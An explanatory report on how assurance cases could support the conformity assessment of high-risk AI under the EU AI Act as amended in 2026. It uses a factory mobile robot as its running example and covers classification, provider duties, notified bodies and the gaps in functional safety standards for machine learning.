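# Assurance cases for certifying high-risk AI under the EU AI Act

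## Why Europe requires risky AI to be assessed, and what an assurance case is

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It sorts AI systems by risk and requires companies to show that their "high-risk" systems meet a list of legal requirements before anyone sells or uses them. In most industries, companies show that they meet legal requirements by following technical standards, but few standards fit software that learns its behaviour from data. Safety engineers have suggested basing the assessment on an assurance case instead, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system meets a stated goal such as acceptable safety.

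Mobile robots that carry parts across a factory floor have traditionally relied on a simple emergency stop to protect people, according to *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (Adler and Klaes, 2022). Engineers can check an emergency stop fairly easily, but it slows the work because the robot also halts when nobody is in danger. Forklift drivers work more smoothly because they adjust their speed and distance to how fast a pedestrian is walking and in which direction, and they notice whether the person has seen them or waved them through. To work as smoothly, a robot needs software that recognises people and judges whether they are in its way. Developers usually train a model on examples to do this, since nobody can write rules for every posture, jacket and lighting condition. The trained model then becomes part of the robot's safety equipment,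 and if it misses a worker or mistakes a raised hand for a signal to go ahead, the robot may drive into someone.

ExamAI, a German research project on testing and auditing AI at work, studied eleven cases. *AI at work* (Becker, Junginger and colleagues, 2021) lists them, including a driverless vehicle that hits a worker, a robot arm that injures a worker's eye, and software that assesses a job applicant's personality from a CV or a video. Seven of the eleven come from personnel management, where the danger is discrimination. The AI Act covers both physical injury and discrimination, since it protects health and safety as well as fundamental rights.

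### The argument for assessment before sale

In 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona, and other fatal crashes of automated vehicles have followed. When a machine-learned component performs a safety function, its errors can contribute to deaths. The plainest reason to require an assessment before a product reaches the market is that it can keep unsafe products from being sold, whereas compensation law deals with the manufacturer only after the harm.

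Europe also has economic reasons to require assessment. Buyers and workers tend to judge a kind of product as a whole, so a few bad accidents with one company's robots may turn them against all robots, including carefully designed ones. Because competitors share the loss, careful manufacturers have an interest in a check that everyone must pass. They also gain from predictable legal decisions, because a company that knows in advance what an authority or a court will accept can work out whether a product is worth developing. Becker and colleagues explain that in Germany, a manufacturer's compliance with standards counts in its favour when questions of liability arise.

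Predictability is worth little to a company if the cost of complying, or the liability that remains after complying, is so high that the product would be unprofitable.

The accidents show that learned software can fail with fatal results, but they do not by themselves show that an assessment would have prevented any particular death. That depends on whether an assessor could have recognised the fault beforehand from documents and test results. Engineers have decades of experience of which precautions work for conventional machinery but much less for learned software, so a certificate could rest on the wrong checks and protect nobody.

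Assessment can also do harm by keeping out products that would make work safer. Adler and Klaes raise this possibility for European machinery rules, whose supporting standards assume that programmers have written out the software in detail. A manufacturer can hardly show that a trained model complies with such standards, so autonomous machines might stay off the European market "even though they would increase safety and the efficiency of workflows". A factory without the robot would keep moving parts with forklifts, whose drivers also hit people. Becker and colleagues add that AI could let machines take over dangerous physical work such as welding. They also suggest that the safety function itself may improve, because trained models already outperform conventional software at some tasks, such as object recognition. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance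 Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) warns that developers may be unable to show that an AI component fails rarely enough if they may rely only on test results, and that innovative systems may therefore never be built.

How often this happens is hard to know, because a product that never reached the market has no accident statistics to compare. But the possibility matters when judging any method of assessment, since an assessor can err by approving a dangerous system or by rejecting a safe one. Stricter demands of the same kind reduce the first error but increase the second. To reduce both, the assessor has to get better at distinguishing safe systems from dangerous ones. The main reason to use assurance cases is the hope that a well-made argument helps with this.

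Europe already had product safety law when the Commission, the EU's executive, decided that AI needed its own rules. The usual explanation is that AI brings risks the older laws did not address. The recitals (explanatory paragraphs) of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the AI Act, list bias, unpredictable behaviour, poor robustness or accuracy, vulnerability to attack and lack of transparency. On this view, the AI Act complements the rules for products such as lifts, toys and medical devices rather than repeating them.

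### From the 2021 proposal to the amended Act

The Commission published its proposal in April 2021, along with a proposal for a new regulation on machinery. Together, the two proposals would have treated AI safety functions in collaborative robots and driverless factory vehicles as high-risk.

The proposal took three years to become law. According to the chronology at europeansources.info, the Council, which represents the member states' governments, settled its position on 6 December 2022, and the European Parliament followed on 14 June 2023. The two reached an informal agreement on 9 December 2023. Parliament endorsed the text on 13 March 2024 and the Council on 21 May. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note that its staff updated in October 2026, mentions one large addition from these negotiations, a chapter on general-purpose AI models such as those behind chatbots.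 The chapter's rules are separate from those for high-risk systems.

The Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is dated 13 June 2024. The Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette, published it on 12 July 2024. It entered into force on 1 August, but the legislators staggered the dates on which its duties begin to apply, choosing 2 August 2026 for one group of high-risk systems and 2 August 2027 for the other.

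Neither date survived. Standards were late, and so were the national authorities that were supposed to supervise the system. Parliament and Council responded with Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. It bears the date 8 July 2026, appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July, six days before the first high-risk duties would have begun to apply. The new dates are:

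| High-risk AI systems | Original date | Date since the amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Systems with a use that the Act lists, such as biometric identification or recruitment | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Systems that are regulated products, or safety components of them | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The European Union justified the delay by citing the cost of going ahead without standards, guidance or authorities in place. As of December 2026, no provider has had to meet the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, so the debate about how to assess these systems is still about future practice.

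A company that has lawfully put at least one unit of a model on the market before the relevant date may keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design has not changed.

The 2026 amendment removed machinery, including the factory robot, from the products to which the high-risk requirements apply directly. Instead, the Commission must write corresponding requirements into the machinery regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. The robot's manufacturer will therefore face much the same requirements under a different law, so the robot remains a fair example of the problem.

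### The terms of the law

The AI Act and European product law share a few terms. The European Commission's *Article 3* page sets out the Act's definitions. A **provider** is a person or organisation that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name or trademark, whether or not it charges for it. In the example, the robot's manufacturer is the provider, even if it hired a specialist to train the model. The factory that uses the robot is a "deployer", which has its own duties. Before sale, the provider must put its system through a **conformity assessment**, the procedure for showing that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements.

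Those requirements are general. The Act requires accuracy and robustness, for instance, but engineers need to know what to test. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes **harmonised standards** as translations of legal requirements into technical specifications. A harmonised standard is a European standard written at the Commission's request by one of three recognised bodies (CEN, CENELEC and ETSI). The Commission then checks whether the finished standard matches the law, and lists it in the Official Journal only if it does.

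Listing matters because of the **presumption of conformity**. Harmonised standards are voluntary, but if a provider follows a listed one, the law presumes that its system meets the requirements, and an authority that disagrees has to disprove it. Without a listed standard, the provider has to show that the system complies. Under *Article 40*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the presumption applies only to the requirements that the standard covers. A standard on record-keeping would give the robot's manufacturer no presumption about whether the robot can detect people.

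This division, with general goals in the law and details in voluntary standards, dates from a European reform in 1985. It has produced many detailed standards in established fields. For machinery, Becker and colleagues found 529 entries in the list of harmonised standards. For high-risk AI, the European Parliament reports that CEN and CENELEC had published one standard by October 2026 and were still developing the rest.

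A **notified body** is an independent organisation that a member state has designated to carry out conformity assessments. It examines the provider's documents, may test the product, and issues a certificate if it is satisfied. **Certification** here means this outside assessment. The alternative is **internal control**, in which the provider checks its own system against the requirements and declares on its own responsibility that the system conforms.

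The AI Act requires a certificate for only some risky AI. The European Commission's *Article 43* page states that for listed uses outside biometrics the provider follows internal control, with no notified body involved. An employer's recruitment software can therefore reach the market on its provider's own assessment, though authorities may still examine it later. The 2021 machinery proposal was stricter about the robot. It required a notified body to test AI safety components and ruled out internal control for the time being, because the Commission considered the risk particularly high and experience with such components was lacking.

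### The assurance case as an alternative basis

The international standard ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026 defines an **assurance case** as a reasoned, auditable document that supports a top-level claim about a system with arguments, evidence and explicit assumptions. For the robot, the top-level claim might be that it is acceptably safe for carrying parts in a certain type of factory hall. The argument would derive this from smaller claims, for example that the robot detects people in its path reliably enough and that it can brake in time. Test results and brake measurements would serve as evidence. The assumptions would state the conditions in the hall that the argument depends on, such as a dry floor and no unaccompanied visitors. An assurance case whose top-level claim is that a system is acceptably safe for a given use is also called a **safety case**, and the nuclear, railway and medical industries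 have long used them.

In an article for KAN, a German commission on occupational safety and standardisation, Adler and Klaes recommend assurance cases for new technologies that may endanger people and with which engineers do not yet have enough experience. They reason that conventional safety standards list the steps a manufacturer must take but omit the argument that a product made this way will be safe. This causes no trouble as long as new products resemble the ones the standard was written for. A robot that interprets human gestures may not resemble them, and an auditor who finds every item on the checklist completed still cannot tell whether the argument applies to the robot.

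Adler and Klaes suggest that where no standard fits, the provider should argue the case for its own system, with precautions chosen for that system, and an assessor should judge whether the argument is good enough. They presented the idea at a workshop with experts from industry, the German statutory accident insurers and several safety and standards bodies. They were thinking mainly of autonomous machinery, but the discussion extended to the AI Act, which was then still a proposal and did not mention assurance cases.

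The suggestion is more demanding for both sides than a checklist. The provider has to explain why its precautions suffice, and the assessor has to understand the explanation well enough to find its weak points. Workshop participants already doubted that different auditors would reach the same verdict on the same case. Even a good assurance case also has the legal disadvantage that it gives no presumption of conformity, which comes only from following harmonised standards or the "common specifications" that the Commission may issue in their place. A provider that relies on an assurance case still has to convince the assessor, or later an authority, that its system meets the law's requirements.

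## How the AI Act has a high-risk system assessed

A provider that wants to sell a high-risk AI system in the EU must recognise that the system is high-risk, collect evidence that it meets the Act's requirements, and use that evidence in a conformity assessment. If the system passes, the provider signs a declaration, attaches the CE mark and monitors the system in use. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the Act with the changes of July 2026 marked. At a few points in the procedure, a provider that has not followed a standard may explain its own solution, and an assurance case could supply that explanation.

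### Which systems count as high-risk

Under Article 6, an AI system can be classed as high-risk by a product route or a listed-use route. On the product route, the system must be a product, or a safety component of a product, under one of the European product laws in Annex I of the Act, such as those on toys, lifts and medical devices. That law must also require a third party to assess the product before sale. If it does not, the system is not high-risk on this route, even if its failure could hurt someone.

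Whether a system is high-risk can depend on the definition of "safety component", which the legislators amended in 2026. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains in its recitals that the old definition was too unclear for providers to apply and risked making too many systems high-risk. A component still qualifies if it fulfils a safety function or if its failure would endanger people or property. Under the amendment, a component has a safety function if the provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property.

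The legislators also excluded AI that serves only user assistance, convenience, performance optimisation and similar purposes unrelated to safety. The next paragraph of Article 6 greatly narrows this exclusion, because such a system still counts as a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety. A provider therefore cannot avoid high-risk classification just by describing its product as a convenience.

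According to Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026), the European Commission's draft guidelines would treat software that optimises combustion in a household gas appliance as a safety component, even if its provider mentions only efficiency, because a malfunction could produce carbon monoxide or cause an explosion or a fire. Most smart-home appliances would stay outside the high-risk class, since their failure would cause discomfort or a higher energy bill.

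The Commission should have issued these guidelines by 2 February 2026. It published a draft on 19 May, before the legislators had adopted the new definition, and the consultation closed in July. The gas example should survive the amendment, because Article 6 still includes the test of what happens on failure. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) reports that the Commission had not adopted a final version by 20 November. Even the final guidelines will not be binding. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) leave authoritative interpretation to the EU's Court of Justice.

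Several product laws let a manufacturer use internal control instead of a third-party assessment if it has followed harmonised standards. Mondaq reports that the draft guidelines still treat such a product as one that "requires" third-party assessment, so the AI system is high-risk if it also meets the other condition.

The listed-use route depends on what the system is for. Annex III lists uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. The employment entries, for instance, include software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates. The essential services entries include credit scoring but exclude the detection of financial fraud.

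A system with a listed use can still escape the class if it poses no significant risk of harm. The Act allows this in four situations:

- The system performs a narrow procedural task.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already completed.
- It detects patterns in earlier decisions, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews the result.
- It does preparatory work for an assessment that Annex III covers.

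A system listed in Annex III is always high-risk if it profiles people. According to Legal 500, the Commission's draft holds that human involvement in the decision does not by itself take a system out of the high-risk class, and that a restriction in the terms of use does not help a provider whose marketing promotes a high-risk use.

The provider decides for itself whether it qualifies for this exception. It must document its reasoning before sale, show it to the authorities on request and register the system in a public EU database. Before the amendment, the provider also had to summarise its reasoning in the database entry. Now it only has to name the condition it relies on, so the public can learn that a company considers its recruitment tool a "narrow procedural task" but not why.

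### What the provider must show

The requirements are in Articles 8 to 15, and most describe goals. How fully a system must meet each goal depends on its intended purpose and the state of the art.

Article 9 requires risk management throughout the life of the system. The provider must identify the known and foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, estimate them for normal use and foreseeable misuse, and take measures until the remaining risk is acceptable. It must also evaluate any further risks revealed by data from actual use. The provider must test the system against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that it defined beforehand, so it cannot choose the thresholds after seeing the results. The Act does not say what the thresholds should be and leaves that decision to the provider.

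Article 10 requires training, validation and test data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The provider must look for gaps and for biases that could harm people or discriminate against them. If it cannot find or correct a bias in any other way, it may process sensitive personal data for this purpose under strict conditions. The data must also suit the place and circumstances in which the system will be used. Under Article 42, a provider has a presumption of conformity with this last requirement if it has trained and tested the system on data reflecting the setting of intended use, even if it has not applied a standard. A maker of recruitment software for Portuguese hospitals would benefit from this presumption if its data came from Portuguese hospitals, but it would still have to show that the data were representative and that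 it had examined them for bias.

A high-risk system must record events automatically so that someone can later trace what happened (Article 12). Its instructions must state how accurate it is and which circumstances may reduce its accuracy (Article 13). The people who oversee it must be able to understand its limits, disregard its output and stop it (Article 14). For remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd, two competent people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

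Article 15 requires an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It gives no figures, and could hardly do so, because the same requirement covers both lift doors and programs that rank job applicants. The Commission must encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. Until these exist, a provider has to choose a level and be ready to explain why it is appropriate.

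Article 17 also requires the provider's organisation to have a quality management system, meaning written policies and procedures for matters such as design, testing, data, product changes and reporting serious incidents. The only AI Act standard that the European Parliament counted as published by October 2026 covers quality management.

All this evidence goes into the technical documentation, or technical file. Article 11 requires the file to show that the system complies and to let authorities and notified bodies check this. The minimum contents, listed in Annex IV, include signed and dated test reports, the plan for monitoring after sale, and descriptions of the system, its development, the training data and their origin, and the risk management system. The provider must finish the file before sale, keep it up to date and keep it available for ten years.

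Several items in Annex IV require the provider to give reasons as well as facts. The provider must give the rationale for its main design choices and the assumptions behind them, describe the trade-offs it made to meet the requirements, and explain why its performance metrics suit the system. An engineer who writes assurance cases would recognise these as parts of an argument, but Annex IV does not require the provider to connect them.

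### Who carries out the assessment

Article 43 determines the procedure. The main routes are:

| High-risk AI system | Procedure | Outside assessor |
|---|---|---|
| Listed use outside biometrics, such as recruitment, credit scoring or grading exams | Internal control (Annex VI) | None |
| Biometric system whose provider has fully applied harmonised standards or, where applicable, common specifications | The provider chooses between internal control and Annex VII | Only if the provider chooses one |
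| Any other biometric system on the list | Assessment of quality management and technical file (Annex VII) | Notified body, or a public authority for systems used in policing, immigration or asylum |
| Product under a law in Section A of Annex I, such as a toy, lift or medical device | The product law's own procedure, with the AI Act's requirements added | Notified body, unless the product law offers an alternative and the manufacturer meets its conditions |

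Many high-risk systems therefore never need an outside certificate. Seven of the eight areas in Annex III fall under internal control, including almost all systems used to decide who gets a job, a loan, a university place or asylum. Under internal control, the provider verifies that its quality management system complies with Article 17, examines its own technical file against the requirements, and checks that its development process and monitoring match the file. It may do this without following any harmonised standard, and nobody outside the company has to read the file before the system is sold.

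The Commission can change this without new legislation by the Parliament and Council. Article 43 allows it to require assessment by a notified body for the other listed uses, after considering how well internal control has worked and whether notified bodies have enough capacity. It can hardly judge how well internal control has worked before December 2027, when the requirements for listed uses begin to apply.

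A provider of a biometric system may use internal control only if it has applied the relevant harmonised standards or common specifications in full. If there are none, or if the provider has applied only part of a standard, it must go to a notified body. The lack of standards therefore leads to more outside scrutiny of face recognition, but it does not change who assesses recruitment software.

A notified body that follows Annex VII assesses the quality management system, examines the technical file and may get full access to the training and test data where it needs them. It can demand further evidence or tests, and if the provider's tests do not satisfy it, it must carry out adequate tests itself. As a last resort, it may examine the trained model, including its parameters. If the system fails, the notified body must give detailed reasons for refusing the certificate. If the training data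 caused the failure, the provider must retrain the system before applying again. After approval, the notified body carries out periodic audits. A certificate lasts at most four years for a listed use and five for a regulated product, though the notified body may extend it after a reassessment.

The Commission is now responsible for the outside assessment of biometric systems that run on a general-purpose model from the same provider or belong to a very large online platform or search engine. It must delegate the work to a notified body, which acts on its behalf.

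Regulated products follow the procedure of their own product law. A lift, for example, goes through the lift procedure, but the assessor must also check the AI Act's requirements and the provider's quality management. The same applies if a product also has a listed use. The manufacturer therefore does not need two separate assessments.

In 2026 the legislators added that high-risk AI in a product does not by itself oblige the manufacturer to choose a third-party assessment. If the product law lets manufacturers who follow harmonised standards assess their own products, they may still do so, but under Article 43 only if they have also applied harmonised standards or common specifications that cover all of the AI Act's requirements in Articles 8 to 15.

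Manufacturers cannot meet the condition until such a set of standards exists. Suppose a toy manufacturer follows every toy standard and could have assessed an ordinary toy itself. If the toy contains a high-risk AI component and the AI standards are still missing in August 2028, the manufacturer will need a notified body. The amendment probably protects only manufacturers who can follow both sets of standards, because the recitals describe a manufacturer who relies on harmonised standards for the product law and the AI Act together. The new sentence could also be read as forbidding the outside assessment in the toy example, since the AI would be the only reason for it, but the recitals do not support that reading.

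The rules on who may act as a notified body also changed. Bodies that already assess lifts or medical devices may assess the AI in those products for now, if their existing designation covered certain conditions that the AI Act sets for notified bodies. They must apply for designation under the Act by 28 January 2028. A new Annex XIV classifies designations by product law, by type of biometric system and by technology, with separate codes for text, for images and video, and for generative AI. This should prevent a body that knows lifts but has never examined an image recogniser from certifying one. It matters especially for assurance cases, because assessors need to understand a technology to judge arguments about it.

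### Where a provider may justify its own solution

The Act does not mention assurance cases or require providers to write them. But in several places it requires a provider to account for a solution that no standard covers.

Point 7 of Annex IV is the most important. A provider must list the harmonised standards it has applied. If it has applied none, the technical file must contain "a detailed description of the solutions adopted" to meet the requirements, and a list of any other standards and specifications it used. Since there are hardly any harmonised standards to apply, providers could at first usually have to supply this description and list.

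A provider could describe its solutions in detail, writing that it trained its model on two million images, tested it on fifty thousand more and added a second sensor, without telling an assessor why these measures are enough. But the description under point 7 is part of a file that, under Article 11, must demonstrate compliance. A list of measures demonstrates little unless someone explains how they lead to the required result, and an assurance case gives that explanation systematically. This is the best legal reason for including one in the file, although a provider with a bare list could reply that point 7 requires nothing more.

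Point 7 also has a gap. It requires the description only where a provider has applied no harmonised standards, so a company that has applied a single standard, such as one on record-keeping, could claim to be exempt. Article 17 helps by requiring the provider's quality management system to state the means of ensuring compliance wherever standards do not cover all the requirements or the provider has not applied them in full. A provider could name the assurance case as that means and set rules for who writes it, who reviews it and when it needs revision.

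Article 41(5) comes closest to requiring an argument. The Commission may adopt common specifications if the standardisation bodies fail to deliver suitable harmonised standards and it expects none within a reasonable period. A provider that does not comply with these specifications must "duly justify" that its own technical solutions meet the requirements to an equivalent level or better. An assurance case suits this task well, because its top-level claim can be that the solutions are at least equivalent. Suppose a specification required human review of every rejected job application, and a provider preferred to review a sample and monitor the results for each group of applicants. Its case would have to show that this catches at least as many wrongful rejections. The specification would give the provider a definite benchmark, which point 7 of Annex IV does not. But Article 41(5) applies only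 once the Commission has adopted specifications for the requirement in question.

An assurance case could also be useful after the assessment, since an authority that gives its reasons can require a provider to demonstrate conformity at any time. The engineers who built the system may have left by then, and a document recording why they thought their evidence was sufficient would be easier to defend than test reports alone.

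However, a conventional safety case would not satisfy the Act. Its top-level claim covers only safety, while the Act also protects people from discrimination and other violations of their rights. The Act also requires logs and instructions, for example, whether or not they support the safety argument, and Annex IV prescribes contents for the technical file that an argument cannot replace. The practical solution would be to include the assurance case in the technical file and have it refer to the test reports, data descriptions and risk analysis that the file must already contain. This would partly answer the complaint that assurance cases add a second layer of paperwork, though the argument would still take time to write.

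How much the procedure improves an assurance case depends on who reads the case. If no standards cover a biometric system, a notified body would examine the argument and could run its own tests where it had doubts. A provider of recruitment software would both write and assess its own case. An assurance case is of little use without an honest account of its weak points, but a company assessing itself has little to gain legally from giving one.

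### What the 2026 amendment did to machinery

The factory robot was the original example for assurance cases, but the Act's procedure no longer applies to it. Annex I has two sections. Products in Section A, such as toys and lifts, must meet the AI Act's requirements directly. For products in Section B, which include cars, trains and aircraft, sector-specific law governs nearly everything. The legislators moved machinery from Section A to Section B in 2026. Article 6 still determines whether the AI in a machine is high-risk, but Articles 8 to 15, 17 and 43 do not apply to it directly.

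The Commission will set the corresponding requirements for the Machinery Regulation, Regulation (EU) 2023/1230, in delegated acts, which Parliament or the Council can block. These acts must reflect Articles 8 to 15 of the AI Act and its articles on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and serious incidents. They are not required to reflect Article 41, so the robot's manufacturer cannot count on them to include that article's rule on equivalent solutions. Until machinery has its own AI standards, a manufacturer that follows the AI Act's harmonised standards will also have a presumption of conformity under the Machinery Regulation.

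The legislators' reason, given in the recitals, is that applying both laws to machines "might lead to overlaps" and that the specific nature of the sector calls for simpler rules in one place. This reason has some merit, since a robot manufacturer already has to analyse and document its machine's risks and protect people from moving parts. But the legislators also maintain that the AI Act complements product law, and they point out that manufacturers may already combine the risk management and paperwork for the two. Lifts and medical devices stayed in Section A, although their makers could complain of the same overlap. For these products, the Commission must instead specify by 2 August 2027 which AI Act requirements it can limit because the product law protects people equally well.

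Trade unions have grounds to object to the move, because the people closest to an industrial machine are usually employees. Their protection from AI errors now depends on delegated acts, and if these came late, machines would lack the specific requirements that toys and lifts have. It is also uncertain how well the "health and safety requirements" that the Commission is to add can carry over the AI Act's rules against bias and other harm to fundamental rights. A safety rule would cover a vehicle that recognises workers with dark skin less reliably, because this endangers them, but it might not cover a machine that records how fast each worker moves, which may injure nobody. The legislators can reply that they have required a level of protection consistent with the AI Act and set the same date as for other products.

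The Machinery Regulation, as adopted in 2023, keeps the proposal's requirement that a notified body assess safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". It is disputable whether this phrase covers a model that the manufacturer trains once and then freezes, because such a model no longer evolves when the robot is in use. If it does not, some robots may avoid the compulsory outside assessment. They might even fall outside the high-risk class, which on the product route includes only products that require third-party assessment. The manufacturer of such a robot would then have no notified body to review its assurance case.

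The amendment helps manufacturers gather evidence. Providers of listed systems could already test them in real-world conditions before sale, and providers of Section A products now can too. Member states may allow similar tests for Section B products, including machinery, under a plan agreed with the authority. A robot could then work in a real factory, with safeguards, before its manufacturer has to claim that it is safe there. Providers that buy a model or component must also have a written agreement with the supplier about the information and technical access they need. Without one, a robot manufacturer might be unable to say anything about how its object detector was trained.

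Small and medium-sized enterprises may submit the technical documentation in a simplified form, which the Commission has to design and notified bodies have to accept. This option now also covers "small mid-caps", companies that have just outgrown that category. Small and medium-sized enterprises without partner or linked companies may simplify parts of their quality management system, which previously only microenterprises could do. The requirements for the AI system itself remain the same. If the short form leaves a small company little space to explain an unusual solution, a separate argument may become more useful.

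### From the declaration to a new assessment

Once the assessment is complete, the provider draws up an EU declaration of conformity. In it, the provider states on its sole responsibility that the system meets the requirements, and names the standards it used and any notified body involved. The provider remains responsible even if a notified body has issued a certificate. The provider then affixes the CE mark, in digital form if the system is not physical, and includes the notified body's number if one was involved. Most systems with a listed use must also be registered in the EU database. Systems for critical infrastructure go into national registers instead, and those for policing, migration and border control go into a non-public section of the EU database.

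Article 72 requires the provider to run post-market monitoring, which means collecting and reviewing experience with the system after sale to find out whether it needs correcting. The monitoring plan is part of the technical file, so it must exist before the first sale. The Commission was originally going to prescribe a binding template for the plan, but since the amendment it only has to publish guidance with a voluntary one, by 2 September 2027, so that providers can adapt the monitoring to their own organisation. This freedom would suit a provider with an assurance case, who could choose what to measure based on the assumptions on which the argument depends. If the monitoring shows that the system does not comply, the provider must immediately correct it, disable it or take it off the market.

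A "substantial modification" requires a new conformity assessment. A change is substantial if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the first assessment and it either affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. A provider that expects to retrain its recruitment software every few months can therefore avoid a new assessment each time by describing in the technical file the planned changes and the measures that will keep the system compliant. The Act applies the same principle to systems that keep learning after sale.

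Changes to a trained model are harder to plan for than changes to conventional software, because new training data can alter the model's behaviour in situations the developers did not mean to affect. If a notified body has certified the technical file, the provider must report any change that could affect compliance, and the notified body decides whether the change requires a new assessment or only a supplement to the certificate. Under internal control, the provider alone decides whether a new assessment is needed.

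## Why existing standards leave a gap for AI

A company deciding how accurate its system must be, or how much testing is enough, would normally consult a technical standard. Established safety standards help little with learned software, because engineers wrote them for programs in which a person has specified every step. The standards for the AI Act should eventually help more, but by the start of December 2026 the Commission had listed only one, which covers how a provider organises its work.

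### How functional safety standards work

The EU's Machinery Directive, which the Machinery Regulation is replacing, requires manufacturers to design control systems so that a software fault does not create a hazardous situation. Manufacturers usually start from ISO 12100, a general standard on machine safety. Adler and Klaes describe its three steps, which a manufacturer must take in this order:

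1. Design the hazard away, or limit it. A weaker motor keeps a robot slow, so a collision does less damage.
2. Add technical protection against the hazards that remain, such as a light barrier that shuts the machine down when someone crosses it.
3. Inform users about the intended use and the remaining risk, for example with warning signs.

A manufacturer that could remove a sharp edge may not leave it there and put up a sign.

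Protection of the second kind can itself fail. The light barrier may do nothing when someone crosses it. A shutdown at the wrong moment can also do harm, for instance if a robot brakes so hard that its load falls on someone. Functions that were not added for safety, such as steering, can injure people too. Engineers therefore consider every way each function of the machine could fail and estimate the risk.

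Functional safety is the part of a machine's safety that depends on its control system working correctly, and IEC 61508 is the basic international standard for it. Engineers first rate the risk by parameters such as how bad the injury could be, how often people are near the machine and whether they could get out of the way. The rating gives a **safety integrity level** (SIL) from 1 to 4, where 4 is the strictest. The engineers then look up the level in tables, one for each step of software development, to find suitable measures. For example, a table might recommend a certain kind of code review at SIL 2 and recommend it more strongly at SIL 3. Engineers have some freedom in choosing measures because different combinations can achieve the same level.

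Each level also has a target for the probability of failure. For safety functions that seldom have to act, the targets are:

| Level | Dangerous failures per demand |
|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ |

A "demand" is an occasion when the function has to act, such as a person stepping in front of the robot. At SIL 4, the function may fail on at most one demand in 10,000. For functions that act often or all the time, IEC 61508 sets targets per hour of operation instead.

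Engineers do not apply these figures to software. A manufacturer can measure how often relays of a given type wear out and fail, but software does not wear out. A programmer's mistake is there from the first day, and the program fails whenever the conditions that trigger it occur. IEC 61508 treats every software fault as "systematic" in this sense and reserves the probability targets for random hardware faults. For software it relies on the tables, based on the judgement that a team that follows good practice will make few enough mistakes.

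### Four problems with learned software

Simple protective measures slow the work, so manufacturers turn to machine learning. Safety then depends less on the machine's design and more on a safety function that has to perceive its surroundings and predict what people will do. Adler and Klaes identify four problems with judging such a function by the existing standards.

Hidden assumptions about an AI system's context are one reason existing standards leave a gap. To steer around a pedestrian, a robot has to predict the person's speed and direction, and allow for people it cannot see behind a shelf. Each prediction holds only under certain conditions, and the engineers may not have noticed all of them. An infrared camera, for example, detects workers only if their body heat shows through their clothes, so workers wearing insulated jackets in a cold store might be invisible to the robot. Safety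 standards do require techniques for finding such assumptions, and an auditor can check that the manufacturer applied them. But nobody writes down why applying these techniques should be enough to find every important assumption. That reasoning was sound enough for a light barrier, which depends on few assumptions.

The car industry has already faced this problem. Its functional safety standard, ISO 26262, did not deal adequately with functions that need a good awareness of the surrounding traffic, so the industry wrote another standard, ISO/PAS 21448, for dangers caused by the limits of a system that is working without faults. The first version covered driver assistance with a low level of automation and included a warning that higher levels might need additional measures. Adler and Klaes conclude that such gaps are hard to find when the argument behind a standard is implicit.

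Engineers also cannot foresee every situation. A robot in an open work yard may meet cyclists, and if its engineers never thought of cyclists, its evasive manoeuvre may be wrong for them. The software works as specified, but the specification is unsafe, so an engineer who only looks for deviations from it will not find the danger. The problem is smaller in a closed hall, where the operator controls who and what comes in and engineers can list most of what the robot will meet. Manufacturers can therefore reduce the problem by restricting where customers may use the robot.

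The remaining two problems concern the tables. A standards committee could try to write new tables for machine learning, with measures for each SIL at steps such as collecting data and training the model. Adler and Klaes point out that the new measures for a given level should be as effective as the old ones. The committee could not check this, because the standards do not state how effective the measures for conventional software have to be. Suppose the new table required 50,000 test images at SIL 2. To judge whether that was enough, the committee would need to know how many dangerous faults a SIL 2 code review leaves behind, and IEC 61508 gives no figure.

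The tables have the same weakness for conventional software, yet industry has used them for decades. They rest on experience rather than proof, and engineers can read a conventional program to find out why it failed. Engineers have much less experience with trained models and usually cannot trace an error to a particular line of code.

Even if the committee applied the probability targets to AI, learned models would miss them. In 2022, Adler and Klaes compared the SIL 4 target of 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁵ failures per demand with the error rates of models for common classification tasks. Depending on the task, these models misclassified between one case in ten and one in a thousand (10⁻¹ to 10⁻³), even after developers had applied many of the usual measures to reduce errors. The best models erred at least ten times as often as SIL 4 allows.

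SIL 4 is an extreme comparison for a factory, because IEC 62061, the machinery version of the standard, goes no higher than SIL 3. A model that fails once in a thousand demands would fall within the SIL 2 range for functions that seldom have to act, but a robot in a busy hall might meet ten people an hour, so the hourly targets would apply instead. Even SIL 1 requires fewer than one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours. At ten encounters an hour, that is fewer than one failure in a million encounters, so a model that failed once in a thousand would fail a thousand times too often.

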